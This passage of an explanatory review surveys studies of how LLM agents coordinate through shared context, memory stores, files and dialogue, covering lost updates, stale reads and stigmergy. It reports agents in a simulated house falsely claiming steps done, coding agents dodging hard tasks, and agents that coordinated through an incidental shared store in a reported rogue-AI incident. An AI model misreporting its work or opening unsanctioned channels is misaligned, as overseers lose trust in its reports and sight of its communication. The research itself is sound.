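where $n$ is the proportion of noise and $x = e^{-\lambda M}$ is the probability that no statement about a given topic arrives within the time $M$. If each topic averages one statement in that time and half of all statements are noise, the shared context scores 0.81 and the separate contexts 0.27. With three statements per topic, the scores are close to 1 and 0.86. Separate contexts are also slower in the model, because agents spend time asking each other for what they lack.

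In this two-topic case the shared context does better whatever the values of $x$ and $n$, which is a reason to doubt the comparison. The term $1 - x^2$ is the probability that at least one of the two topics has a recent statement, while $(1 - x)^2$ is the probability that both do, so the shared context has to meet a weaker condition. And because $M$ is a length of time, extra traffic never pushes anything out of the shared context, even though Helmi names overflow as its main weakness. A real context holds a fixed amount of text, so it covers half as much time when the traffic doubles. Helmi ran no experiments with agents, and the index is probably best used as a list of things to measure: how fast information arrives, how much of it is wrong, how long it stays available and how often agents must ask for it.

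### One agent for everyone or one for each user

In *Worse Together* (2026), Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen studied groups in which the information does start out in different places. Several people share a limited resource, and each has their own requests. Either a single agent, the coordinator, serves all of them, or each person has a separate agent. The separate agents can message each other in one version and not in another. The experiments covered 77 scenarios, normally with 20 runs of each arrangement, and up to five models from 2026. There were four settings:

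- Researchers' agents run jobs overnight on a common computing budget that is too small for all of them.
- Programmers' agents compete to get fixes into a software release before a deadline.
- Patients' agents seek urgent appointments at a clinic that is fully booked.
- Personal assistants put together a group food order, a restaurant reservation or a trip.

The coordinator usually did better. With Claude Opus 5, it got 64 percent of the best possible value from the computing budget, compared with 30 percent for agents that could message each other and 7 percent for agents that could not. In the release queue, it scored 92 percent and the messaging team scored 81 percent. Among the personal assistants, it honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did.

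The clinic scenarios show most clearly what a common context adds. In half of them, a patient's urgent facts arrive in one call, and in the other half they arrive over two to five calls. Success meant booking the patient by the deadline and finding a new time for whoever lost their slot. With GPT-5.6-sol, the coordinator succeeded in 96.8 percent of cases when the facts came together, and the team in 92.8 percent. When the facts were scattered, the coordinator's success rate fell about 4 points to 92.6 percent, and the team's fell about 36 points to 56.9 percent.

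Claude Opus 5's agents, by contrast, often failed to act on facts they already had. Its team trailed the coordinator by 12 percentage points even when the facts came together, and by 14 when they were scattered. In 57 percent of the scattered cases that the team missed, the agent handling the patient had every urgent fact by its last action but still didn't make the booking. These agents tended to offer a later day when they should have moved a routine appointment. Paliskara and colleagues then instructed every agent to insist on a same-day visit, to act on facts from other callers, and to book before ending the call. The team's overall success rate rose from 70.5 to 95.3 percent, above the 84.3 percent the coordinator had reached without these instructions.

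Among the personal assistants, success depended heavily on whether the request was in the agent's context before it placed the order or booking. In team runs that ended in an order or booking, the request had been sent to the agent that placed it 94 to 99 percent of the time, but was in that agent's context at that point only 47 to 67 percent of the time. Orders met the request 56 to 68 percent of the time when it was in context, and 19 to 36 percent when it was not. The researchers reran failed cases with software that blocked checkout until the agent had read all its messages. With Claude Opus 5, 73.1 percent of these cases now succeeded, compared with 45.5 percent in plain reruns. Letting only a lead agent check out did hardly better than a plain rerun.

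In teams of four built on Claude Sonnet 5, 66 percent of the agents did something with the computing budget, but in teams of sixteen only 10 percent did. With an extra agent that directed the others and ranked jobs by value, the teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator. This experiment suggests that a coordinator's sole power to decide can matter as much as having everyone's requests in one context.

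### Two agents and one budget

Agents with separate contexts can coordinate if they all rely on the same accurate record. But the way they read and update the record can make it inaccurate. Suppose two of the shop's agents buy supplies from a shared $100 budget, and the notebook contains the entry "remaining: 100".

1. Agent A reads 100, and so does agent B.
2. A spends $60 and calculates that $40 remain. B does the same.
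3. A writes 40 in the notebook, and B writes 40 over it.

The notebook now lists the remaining budget as $40, and both agents would give the same figure if asked. There are no conflicting entries and no error message, but the agents have spent $120, which is $20 more than they had. Database engineers call this a lost update, because B's write erased the effect of A's purchase.

The agents' beliefs agree with each other and with the notebook, and all of them are wrong. Asking each agent in private would not reveal the problem, but a bank statement or a list of purchases would. If each agent had written "subtract 60" instead of the new total, the notebook would have shown a balance of −20, which would have exposed the overspending but not prevented it.

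To prevent it, the store can give each entry a version number and accept a new value only if the version has not changed since the agent read it. Suppose both agents read version 1. A's write creates version 2, so the store rejects B's write. B then has to read the entry again and finds 40. The rejection comes too late if B has already paid, so the agents must first reserve the money in the notebook and pay only after the store accepts the reservation.

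Ordinary programs can lose updates too, but a language model may take seconds or minutes between reading an entry and writing a new version, so other agents have more time to change it. In *S-Bus* (Khan, 2026), four agents wrote to the same entry at once, and each new write replaced the previous one. Agents silently overwrote each other's work in all 20 trials.

### Guarantees about out-of-date reads

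An outdated copy can cause errors even if no agent overwrites another's work. In an example from Khan, two agents read a shared description that specifies a PostgreSQL database. While they work, a third agent changes the description to SQLite, a different database system. The first two then save a script and a set of tests in separate files, both written for the wrong database.

The *S-Bus* software deals with this by logging which version of each entry an agent has fetched. When the agent tries to save its work, the software rejects the write if any of those entries has changed. In a test where agents planned data pipelines, 590 of 639 writes used out-of-date information without this check, compared with none of 638 with it. The log has to cover an agent's whole session, because agents often rely on text they fetched many steps earlier. Only 26 percent of the entries the agents used were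 fetched within the same step.

*Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective* (2026) divides the consistency of shared memory into two problems. One is when, and in what order, an agent's writes become visible to the others, and the other is how a reader should reconcile entries that conflict or are out of date. At the time, it noted, neither had a formal definition. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, has since supplied definitions that bear mainly on timing. The central one is stale generation. Agent $i$ reads an entry at time $r_i$ and writes its result at time $w_i$. Another agent $j$ writes a different value to the entry at time $w_j$, and

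$$r_i < w_j < w_i$$

The budget example fits this definition. Agents A and B both read 100 at time 0, A writes 40 at time 1, and B writes at time 2 based on the old value. B's read was accurate when B made it, so guaranteeing accurate reads is not enough. Either the entry must stay fixed until B has finished, or the store must recheck the entry before accepting B's write.

Khan arranges four such failures into a hierarchy of guarantees, in which each level also includes the ones before it.

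| Level | Failure it newly rules out | Example at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | The two buyers overdraw the budget |
| L1 | Stale generation | The store rejects B's outdated total |
| L2 | Causal cascade: a result survives although the result it was built on has been cancelled | The web agent's repair plan stays in force after the database agent withdraws the finding behind it |
| L3 | Tool-effect reordering: actions take effect in the wrong order | An agent orders a backup and then a deletion, and the deletion happens first |
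| L4 | Phantom tool: an agent calls a tool that has disappeared since it made its plan | A developer removes the rollback tool while the deployment agent is planning to use it |

Khan notes that the four failures could be added in 24 different orders, and chose this one for practical reasons. Proof-checking software verified a design for every level, but L3 and L4 have not yet run with live agents. None of the levels requires the stored information to be true. If yesterday's disk alarm is still in the notebook and no agent changes it, even an L4 system lets every agent act on it.

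How often stale generation happens depends on how the agents work. In tests with GPT-4o, it occurred in every session where an editor and a reviewer both read a document before either wrote to it, in 35 percent of sessions where three agents handled a support ticket, and in 1 percent of sessions where one agent made a plan and another carried it out. Khan designed the first and last setups to produce extreme results.

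Khan found no cases in the logs of 600 runs of existing agent systems. These runs were the 48 percent of the collection that could be converted for analysis, and few of them had agents that read and then changed shared entries. Stale generation occurred in 90 of 100 sessions where several agents could edit a workspace modelled on a published template. Khan also reproduced a silent lost update in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance.

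Reading outdated data does not always change what an agent does. Khan reran agents' decisions, supplying the current value where it had originally been missing. The reviewer reached a different verdict in all 43 cases, and an engineer reached a different solution in 18 of 33. The editor, which was writing its own text anyway, made no meaningful change in 100 cases.

Prevention can add little overhead. A store can lock an entry while an agent works on it. Locking cost up to 1.6 times as much as no protection with GPT-4o and up to 2.3 times as much with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The store can instead let agents work without locks and check for changes at the end, so that they redo only rejected work. With few conflicts, the clearest overhead from checking was about 8 percent more tokens, on one of three workloads. With many conflicts, each rejection led to roughly one repeated generation.

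### Contradictions and lost sources

Well-timed writes don't settle disagreements between agents. When several agents wrote one text together in the *S-Bus* experiments, the version check preserved every agent's contribution, but all of the finished texts contained contradictions, compared with 85.6 percent when later writes erased earlier ones. Khan therefore recommends the check for agents that each write their own part and consult the others' work, but not for agents that all edit the same text.

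*Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* tested how the memory service MemClaw, a working product, handles contradictions and the other failures on the paper's list. The researchers built both MemClaw and the software that tested it, and they did not compare it with any other system. They were therefore reporting on their own product, though several of their figures are unflattering.

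In the test of contradictions, pairs of entries gave different values for the same fact, such as the region where a billing service runs. MemClaw accepted both entries in 90 cases, and it marked the older one as outdated every time. But it rejected 206 of the 400 entries as duplicates before checking for contradictions. "Billing runs in region A" and "billing runs in region B" are almost the same text. Some of the rejections came from a lack of variety in the test sentences, but the researchers could not say how many.

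Such a rejection hides a disagreement, as overwriting does, but it preserves the older value. The rule for accepted entries also has a weakness, because it keeps whichever entry arrived last. If an agent copies yesterday's disk alarm into the store this morning as a current fact, the copy can replace a correct reading from last night.

New information spread quickly. Each of eight test facts turned up in the first search after the service had saved it, typically in under a second. In a larger test, agents in the same group found a new entry in 117 of 120 attempts. They missed it in the other three, probably because similar entries ranked above it. Ding and colleagues describe a more serious version of this problem, in which a months-old summary overrides newer evidence because a search ranks it higher. An agent can therefore rely on outdated information even when the store is up to date.

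MemClaw was less reliable at keeping information within a group of agents. Searches restricted to one group returned another group's private entries in 72 of 164 attempts. A separate flaw let an agent with limited rights open another group's entry directly if it had the entry's identifier. The operators fixed that flaw a day after the measurements, and all 36 new attempts to exploit it failed.

MemClaw did best at keeping track of sources. The researchers stored 50 chains of four entries, each made up of an observation, a hypothesis, a remedy and a check of the result. They could trace every chain back to its start and identify the right author at each step. The test software had recorded the links between entries, so the test shows only that MemClaw preserves links it is given. Language-model agents may not supply them. If the web agent rewrites "disk full" in its own words and leaves out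 the link, its entry looks like a second measurement.

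## Coordination through a shared store without messages

The agents at the shop know that they are a team and that the others read the notebook, but agents can coordinate without knowing either. If one agent leaves its work where another happens to look, the second can build on it, even if the first never meant to communicate and the second doesn't know that any other agent exists.

### Traces, signals and influence

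Biologists call this kind of coordination stigmergy. The French entomologist Pierre-Paul Grassé introduced the idea in 1959 to explain why social insects work as if they were alone while their collective activity appears coordinated (Theraulaz and Bonabeau, 1999, *A Brief History of Stigmergy*). A termite building a nest drops a ball of mud that carries a scent. The scent makes other termites more likely to drop their mud in the same place, and the heap grows into a pillar without any termite having a plan of the nest. *Stigmergy as a Universal Coordination Mechanism I* (Heylighen, 2016) gives the general principle that work leaves a trace in the environment, and the trace stimulates further work by the same agent or by others.

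Theraulaz and Bonabeau distinguish quantitative from qualitative stigmergy. In quantitative stigmergy, a stronger trace makes the same response more likely, as with the termites' scent. In qualitative stigmergy, different traces lead to different actions. Software agents mostly rely on the qualitative kind. For example, a failing test may lead an agent to repair some code, while a note that another agent has started the repair may lead it to choose a different task.

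A trace can carry information without influencing another agent. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) distinguish these two properties for messages in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. It shows positive listening if some message from another agent makes it behave differently than it would have without one.

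Lowe and colleagues found that an agent's messages can partly predict its own actions even when they tell the other agent nothing. They trained pairs of agents by trial and error on simple games in which each agent could send a symbol before both chose an action, and the payoffs changed at random every round. In the games with two actions, the mutual information between an agent's symbol and its next action was 0.202. They then trained agents whose messages the software replaced with random ones before they arrived, so the other agent could learn nothing from them. The mutual information between the symbols these agents tried to send and their actions was almost the same, at 0.198.

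The correlation arose because the same layers of a neural network produced both the symbol and the action. When the researchers used separate networks, the figure fell to 0.028. In the normal games, changing a message had almost no effect on the other agent's choice in 89 percent of two-action games and in almost all eight-action games.

An observer who only compares messages with behaviour can see communication where there is none. To find out whether a message affects what an agent does, an experimenter has to change or block the message and see whether the agent acts differently. A shared store needs the same test, because a log can record that an agent read an entry without showing whether the entry changed what the agent did.

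### Two halves of one calculation

In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test at Tampere University. Each run had four agents built on the same model. Two agents each held half of one calculation, and the other two had short arithmetic problems they could solve alone.

In one version of the calculation, the first agent must find $C_A$, the sum of the digits of a six-digit number, and the second must find $C_B$, the sum of the digits of a different number. Both agents are told to find $C_A$ times $C_B$, but neither has the other's number. In a second version, $C_A$ and $C_B$ are remainders after division by 97, and the answer is their sum.

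The prompt describes the store as attached to the agent's own workspace, so that the agent doesn't have to "recompute intermediate work". It does not mention other agents, sharing or messages. At each of at most 20 steps, an agent can list the entry names, read an entry, write one or submit its answer. The list doesn't show who wrote an entry. The prompt also gives the ordinary advice to "check your workspace again before submitting".

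One run with GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, went as follows:

1. All four agents list the store and find it empty.
2. Agent 0 adds the digits of 861298, gets 34 and saves it under the name $C_B$. It notes that nobody has supplied $C_A$, so it will save the part it knows. Three seconds later, agent 2 adds the digits of 659838 and saves 39 under the name $C_A$.
3. Both agents list the store again, and each now sees the name of the half it lacks.
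4. Agent 0 reads 39, and agent 2 reads 34.
5. Both list the store once more and submit 34 × 39 = 1326, which is correct.

The run took just under three minutes. Meanwhile, the other two agents each had to find the eighth term of a number sequence, and both saved their results under the name "eighth_term". The second agent's 77 overwrote the first agent's 52, a lost update like the one in the shop's budget. The first agent then read 77, judged it incorrect and submitted 52, which was right.

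That agent could recognise the wrong value because it could do the whole calculation itself, but agent 0 had no way to check the 39. If agent 2 had added its digits wrongly, both agents would probably have submitted the same wrong product.

### A private store and a second look

Abrahamsson and colleagues counted cross-agent reads and joint successes. A cross-agent read occurs when any of the four agents reads an entry whose current value another agent wrote. A joint success occurs when the two agents that each have half the calculation both submit the correct answer.

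A second researcher from the same group rebuilt the software from a written description, without access to the original code. In early November 2026, the researchers ran a set of controlled comparisons on both versions, having fixed the design in advance. In one comparison, they gave each agent a private store but left the prompts and operations unchanged. In another, they removed the advice to check the workspace again. The table shows the results for GPT-6 Astra. Each cell gives the number of runs out of 50, first for the original software and then for the rebuilt version.

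| Store | Advice to check again | Cross-agent read | Joint success | At least one half saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Yes | 50 and 50 | 49 and 47 | 50 and 50 |
| Shared | No | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 28 and 23 |
| Private | Yes | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 50 and 50 |
| Private | No | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 27 and 20 |

The agents never succeeded jointly when their stores were private. Because nothing else changed, this is good evidence that the shared entries affected what the agents submitted, which is what Lowe and colleagues mean by listening. Agents with private stores used them more, averaging 6.2 operations each compared with 5.0 in the original software, as they kept looking for a value that could not arrive.

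The advice to check again mattered because of timing. Every agent with half the calculation listed the store's contents at its first step, when the store was still empty, and its partner typically wrote at the next step. An agent that never looked again missed the entry. With the advice, 99 of 100 GPT-6 Astra agents in the original software and 97 of 100 in the rebuilt version listed the contents after their partner had written. Without the advice, none did, and fewer agents saved their half, so there was also less to find.

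The effect was weaker for a smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini. In the original software, removing the advice reduced the number of runs with cross-agent reads from 33 to 11 out of 50. In the rebuilt version, removing it made no clear difference, as cross-agent reads occurred in 6 of 29 usable runs with the advice and 6 of 39 without it.

In a further comparison, the researchers placed both halves in the shared store before the agents started. All four models they tried found and used them. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, which hardly ever succeeded with an empty store, succeeded in 48 and 50 of 50 runs respectively in the original software. The store held only correct values, so the comparison doesn't show how often the agents would have noticed a false one.

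### Nine models and a second set of prompts

The main study came before these comparisons and covered nine models from three companies. The second researcher ran them first with prompts of their own and then with the original prompts. The table shows how many usable runs had each result.

| Model | Original software: cross-agent read | Original software: joint success | Rebuilt, original prompts: cross-agent read | Rebuilt, new prompts: cross-agent read |
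|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 50 of 50 | 48 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 41 of 50 |
| GPT-5.4 | 50 of 50 | 34 of 50 | only one usable run | 2 of 33 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 26 of 49 | 12 of 49 | 7 of 28 | 0 of 50 |
| GPT-5 nano | 45 of 49 | 15 of 49 | 42 of 50 | 17 of 50 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 of 40 | 30 of 40 | 50 of 50 | no usable runs |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 4 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6 of 96 | 1 of 96 | 4 of 47 | 0 of 50 |
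| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 49 | 0 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

Models higher in their makers' lineups did not consistently read other agents' entries more often. OpenAI's smallest model read them in most runs, Google's Pro model never did, and Anthropic's smaller model did so far more often than its larger one.

Most of the variation came from whether agents saved their half. Agents on Gemini 3.7 Flash never did in 100 runs of the original software, and agents on Claude Sonnet 5 did in 9 of 50. When a list showed an agent an entry that another had written, a cross-agent read followed in 493 of 501 runs. A low rate in the table therefore doesn't show that a model is wary of data from unknown sources, because its agents may have had nothing to find. The two agents never both got the right answer in the 1,214 usable runs without a cross-agent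 read.

The new prompts produced weaker results. They stated explicitly that each agent did not have the other value, and they let each agent choose its own names for entries. GPT-6 Astra's agents still read each other's entries in 41 of 50 runs, but both got the right answer in only 13. The wording may explain part of the drop, but the rebuilt software also ran the four OpenAI models at a lower reasoning setting in this test, and two technical details distorted the counts.

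The software accepted an agent's reply only if it consisted of a single JSON object, which is text in a fixed format that here names the next operation. Claude Haiku 4.5 often wrote a sentence or two before the object. The software rejected those replies and discarded all 50 of the model's runs. A rule that ignored text outside the JSON object would have accepted 308 of the 309 rejected replies.

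With the original prompts, the rebuilt software still lost 49 of GPT-5.4's 50 runs despite that more tolerant rule, because the model put several objects in one reply. The model had not done this in the original software, which reached it by a different route. Abrahamsson and colleagues later sent 50 identical requests to GPT-5.4 mini in two ways. None of the requests sent directly to OpenAI produced a reply with several objects, but 7 of those sent through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to model providers, did.

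Losing runs to rejected replies can bias the results as well as shrink the sample. In one set of GPT-5.4 mini runs, 87 of 173 rejected replies began with an instruction to write to the store, so the software was removing many of the agents that were about to leave something for a partner.

The other detail was key collision, where agents pick the same name for different things. GPT-5 nano had cross-agent reads in 17 runs, but this count overstates coordination because most of the reads were collisions. Its agents saved their work under names such as "calc" and "temp", and in 61 of 76 cross-agent reads, an agent returned to a name it had used itself and got a value that another agent had since stored there. The agents never listed the store in those tests, so they could not have discovered unfamiliar entries that way. Only 2 of the 17 runs included a cross-agent read of a name the reading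 agent had not used itself. No run with this model and these prompts ended in joint success.

The original study also has a weakness, because its lead researcher had seen early figures from the new prompts before running most of the main study. The comparisons with the private store and the missing advice don't have this problem, because both researchers committed to the design before running them and exchanged results only after both had finished.

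### Whether any agent meant to communicate

The experiment shows that agents used each other's work and that this changed their answers, but not that any agent wrote an entry for another to read. GPT-6 Astra's agents saved their halves about as often in a private store as in a shared one, as they would if they were keeping notes for themselves. But the two conditions looked identical to them, so the similar rates can't rule out that some agents hoped another agent would read their entries in both. A test of intent would have to vary what the writer knows about who can read the store.

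The agents' written reasoning supports the same conclusion. In the main study's original runs, 381 agents with half the calculation made a cross-agent read. Abrahamsson and colleagues found that only 21 of them referred to another worker, agent or process in their reasoning, and 14 of those were Claude Haiku 4.5 agents. Twenty of the 21 did so before they had seen any entry from another agent, so they were probably guessing from the task. None of the 100 GPT-6 Astra agents mentioned anyone else. However, a model may leave things out of its written reasoning, so the lack of a mention is only weak evidence.

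Most of these agents were perhaps just searching for a missing variable when they read the store. The task names $C_A$ and $C_B$, so both agents had the same vocabulary without negotiating it. Of the 615 cross-agent reads in the original runs, 396 used a name from the tasks. The shop's agents had no such common names, so the web agent's search for "timeout" missed the database agent's entry. The study also leaves open what would happen with longer tasks or with agents on different models, since every run used four copies of one model.

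Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reported that agents under test on OpenAI's infrastructure also coordinated through an incidental shared store in July 2026, outside such experiments. Abrahamsson and colleagues recommend that developers treat any cache, scratch directory or memory service that several agents can reach as a communication channel. They advise giving each agent its own space unless sharing is intended, and recording the author of every entry. The number of cross-agent reads could then serve as a warning signal, provided it excludes collisions like those on "calc" and "temp".

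### Coding agents that divide work through files

Some developers deliberately use shared files to divide work among agents that exchange few or no messages. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an experiment at Anthropic in early 2026. Sixteen agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. They worked in a shared repository, which keeps every version of the code, and no agent directed the others.

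Before starting a task, an agent claimed it by adding a small text file to the repository. If two agents claimed the same task, the repository software forced the second to choose another. After finishing, the agent merged its changes with the other agents' work and deleted the claim. Each new session began with an empty context, so the agents relied on progress notes from earlier sessions, including lists of approaches that had failed. In two weeks, for just under $20,000, they produced 100,000 lines of code that could compile Linux, though the compiler still needed outside help with some steps.

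The method worked well while there were many separate failing tests, because each agent could take a different one. It stopped working well when the agents had to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. This was one large task, so every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes. Using sixteen agents did not speed up the work.

Carlini solved this by changing the test to compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with the established compiler GCC, and only the rest with the agents' compiler. Different agents now met different failures, which in stigmergy's terms were the traces they responded to, so they repaired different parts of their compiler.

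At Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, agents had trouble even claiming tasks. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that the company's first design gave all agents equal status and one shared file where they could see what others were doing, claim tasks and update their progress. Agents had to lock the file before changing it, but they held the lock too long, failed to release it or changed the file without it. Twenty agents got about as much done as two or three would have.

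Cursor then dropped the locks and rejected any write based on an outdated copy, much like the version checks that Khan tested. This was more robust, but the agents began to avoid difficult tasks and make small, safe changes instead. No agent took responsibility for the project as a whole. The shared file showed which tasks others had taken, but it gave the agents no reason to take the hard ones.

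Dividing the agents into planners and workers solved most of these problems. In the final design, which Lin describes in *Towards self-driving codebases*, planners break up the work and write no code, while each worker completes one task on its own copy of the code. Workers don't communicate with each other. When a worker finishes, the system sends its report to the planner that set the task, so the design brings back some messages, but only between levels of the hierarchy. The system peaked at about 1,000 saved changes an hour while building a web browser.

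Cursor also stopped requiring the code to be free of errors before every change. Under that rule, a single typo could halt all work while many agents rushed to fix it and got in each other's way. Lin reports that without the rule, the error rate stayed low and steady, though the code needed a final clean-up before release.

Even with planners, two agents could understand the same project in incompatible ways. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin describes cases where planners unaware of each other built the same component differently. Cursor now instructs planners to make sure agents on different branches of the work don't decide the same question. Agents also record their decisions in shared design documents, and code that depends on a decision links to the document that records it. If two documents conflict, another agent merges them, and the result reaches the affected code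 through the links.

Another addition, the Field Guide, is a folder of notes that the agents write and edit. Software puts the folder's index into every agent's context at the start, so each agent gets at least that part of the shared memory without having to decide to look for it.

In July 2026 Cursor compared its old and new systems by having each rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual. With the model Grok 4.5, the old system produced more than 70,000 conflicts between agents' changes before Cursor paused it in the second hour. The new one produced fewer than 1,000 in four hours. The old system also split the code into 54 packages, including three separate attempts at handling SQL, the language of database queries. The new one ended up with nine packages.

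With four combinations of models, Cursor's new system passed between 73 and 85 percent of a hidden set of tests within four hours, while the old one passed between 11 and 77 percent. Cursor reported these figures for its own product. They don't show how much the shared documents contributed, because Cursor had also replaced its version control software, added reviewers and assigned a neutral agent to resolve conflicts.

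## Private world models and what dialogue does to them

Cursor's agents could all open the same design documents, but two robots in different rooms have no shared view. Each has to keep its own record of where things are, and can learn about the rest of the house only by going there or hearing from the other. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür (2026), in *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue*, tested whether conversation brings their records closer together. Talking almost completely stopped the robots from duplicating each other's actions, but they completed fewer tasks.

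### Two maps of one house

The tests took place in a simulated home and used tasks from the PARTNR benchmark, such as putting an apple on the kitchen counter. One language-model agent controlled a four-legged robot and another controlled a humanoid. Both robots could fetch and carry things, but only the humanoid could clean them, fill them or switch them on.

Each agent had a private world graph, a tree that branched from the house into rooms, then furniture, then objects. The graph grew as the agent explored, so a cup in a closed cupboard appeared only once the agent had opened the cupboard. Before each decision, the software put the current graph into the agent's context as text, so an experimenter could read exactly what information the agent had.

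To compare two graphs, Dongre and Hakkani-Tür leave out the branches and treat each graph as a list of things. Let $V_i$ be the set of things that agent $i$ has seen. Observation convergence is the number of things both agents have seen, divided by the number that at least one of them has seen:

$$OC = \frac{|V_0 \cap V_1|}{|V_0 \cup V_1|}$$

Each agent also has a belief set $B_i$, which contains everything in $V_i$ plus everything its partner has mentioned in messages. Belief convergence is the same fraction calculated from $B_0$ and $B_1$. The alignment gap is belief convergence minus observation convergence. It should show how much dialogue adds to the overlap the agents get from exploring the same places.

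Suppose the first agent has seen an apple, a bowl and a cup, and the second has seen the cup and a dish. They have seen four objects between them but only the cup in common, so observation convergence is 1/4. If the first agent mentions the bowl, the second agent's belief set becomes bowl, cup and dish. The two sets now share two of four objects, so belief convergence is 1/2. If the first agent instead mentions a xylophone that does not exist, the second agent's set becomes cup, dish and xylophone. The sets then share one of five objects, and belief convergence falls to 1/5.

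Two other measures describe the messages themselves. Information novelty is the fraction of the things in a message that the sender has seen and the receiver has not. Belief-sensitive messaging compares this fraction with what the sender could have mentioned:

$$BSM = p_{\text{ment}} - p_{\text{base}}$$

Here $p_{\text{ment}}$ is the probability that a thing the sender mentions is new to the receiver, and $p_{\text{base}}$ is the probability that a thing the sender has seen is new to the receiver. In the example, the second agent has not seen two of the three things the first agent has seen, so $p_{\text{base}}$ is 2/3.

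| The first agent mentions | Belief convergence | Alignment gap | Information novelty | Belief-sensitive messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bowl | 1/2 | +1/4 | 1 | +1/3 |
| The cup | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | −2/3 |
| A non-existent xylophone | 1/5 | −1/20 | 0 | −2/3 |

A negative score in the last column is not always a fault, because agents that plan together have to mention things they both know about, as in "you take the cup".

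### Less duplication, fewer finished tasks

Dongre and Hakkani-Tür compared silent agents with agents that could write to each other freely. In one version of the messaging setup, sending a message takes up a turn in which the agent could have moved or picked something up. In the other, an agent can send a message and act in the same reply. They also ran each version with a prompt that encouraged more messages. The table gives their results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

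| Messages | Task success | Identical simultaneous actions | Messages per task | Alignment gap | Gap without things neither agent had seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.706 | 0.941 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Costed | 0.529 | 0.015 | 3.8 | −0.15 | +0.19 |
| Costed, encouraged | 0.471 | 0.000 | 4.2 | −0.15 | +0.17 |
| Free | 0.412 | 0.224 | 13.4 | −0.05 | +0.06 |
| Free, encouraged | 0.392 | 0.014 | 19.2 | −0.07 | +0.12 |

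When two silent agents chose an action at the same moment, they picked the same action and target 94 percent of the time, probably because both ran on the same model. This almost never happened when agents could send messages that used up turns, but the success rate fell by 18 percentage points. The success rate also fell by 37 points for Claude 3.5 Haiku and by 5 for Mistral Large. The lost turns don't explain the drop, because the success rate was even lower when messages used no turns.

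The rate of identical actions is a rough measure of wasted effort. As defined, it would count two agents that both wait, and it misses different actions that interfere with each other, such as one agent closing a cupboard the other is about to use. Duplication may also have helped the silent agents, since a task can still succeed if one of the two agents working on it fails.

The reported numbers need some caution because some are inconsistent. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür give the sample as 80 tasks and report a success rate of 0.706. If each task either succeeds or fails, that rate is impossible with 80 tasks, since 56 successes would give 0.700 and 57 would give 0.713. All five success rates would fit a sample of 51. For the free channel with encouragement, the paper lists an alignment gap of −0.07, but the two scores it is based on differ by 0.12.

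Dongre and Hakkani-Tür blame the content of the messages. In the costed version, only 59 of 511 mentions, or 12 percent, referred to things that only the sender had seen and so could inform the receiver. Of the rest, 337 referred to things neither agent had seen, 110 to things both had seen, and 5 to things only the receiver had seen.

In one task where the agents could message each other freely, they had to move a kettle, a lamp and a backpack to the entryway and then put all three on a chair in the dining room. One agent began by reporting that the kettle was already in the entryway, though no one had moved it. Its partner had just failed to find a kettle in the kitchen, but confirmed the move anyway. When the first agent then wrote that it could not find the kettle, the partner corrected it, saying that step was "already complete". They agreed to skip the lamp and the backpack, then falsely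 reported placing the kettle on a chair. The talking agents completed none of this task, whereas silent agents had completed 83 percent of it.

Other runs ended early in a similar way. One agent reported that a stage was finished, its partner confirmed, and both stopped. In the same tasks, silent agents kept working and finished the remaining steps.

Dialogue could also help. In a task with a toy pineapple and some toy food, one agent told the other the exact names of both objects and of the counter where it had put the pineapple. The pair completed the whole task, while silent agents completed a third of it. Status reports like these were the most informative messages in the costed version, scoring about zero on belief-sensitive messaging, compared with −0.155 for messages about plans. When messages were free, their score fell to −0.194, as agents kept sending nearly identical updates.

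### What the alignment gap misses

The belief set has a flaw that matters for the kettle, because a mentioned object enters the receiver's set but not the sender's. If the first agent believes in the xylophone it has mentioned, its belief set should be apple, bowl, cup and xylophone, and the second agent's should be cup, dish and xylophone. They share two of five objects, so belief convergence should rise from 1/4 to 2/5. The published formula instead gives 1/5, a drop in convergence, even though the agents have come to share a false belief.

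If the second agent replies "I'll fetch the xylophone", the word enters the first agent's set too. The score rises to 2/5, though neither agent's beliefs have changed. A negative gap can therefore mean either that the agents' beliefs have drifted apart or that they both believe the same made-up thing.

The positive figures in the last column of the table are also weaker evidence than they look, because the corrected gap cannot be negative, whatever the agents write. Once the things neither agent had seen are excluded, every remaining mention is of something at least one of them has seen. Such a mention either changes nothing or adds to the receiver's set something already in the sender's, which increases the overlap. The size of the gap measures how much real information the messages carried, but the fact that it is positive doesn't confirm that accurate dialogue aligns beliefs.

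A thing that neither agent has seen may be an object in the task's instructions that they haven't found yet, rather than an invention. In the pineapple task, one agent reported that the pineapple and the food were together on the counter, and the analysis classed one of these three things as seen by neither agent. The analysis uses the latest saved copy of each graph, which may lag behind what the agent has just seen. But a check with a second language model suggests that the main count missed many mentions of unseen things. In 60 messages, the second model found 206 mentions, compared with 63 by the original method, and classed 168 of the 206 as unseen by both agents. The original method found fewer because it recognises only the simulator's exact names, such as "counter_68", while agents with free messages mostly wrote phrases like "the lamp".

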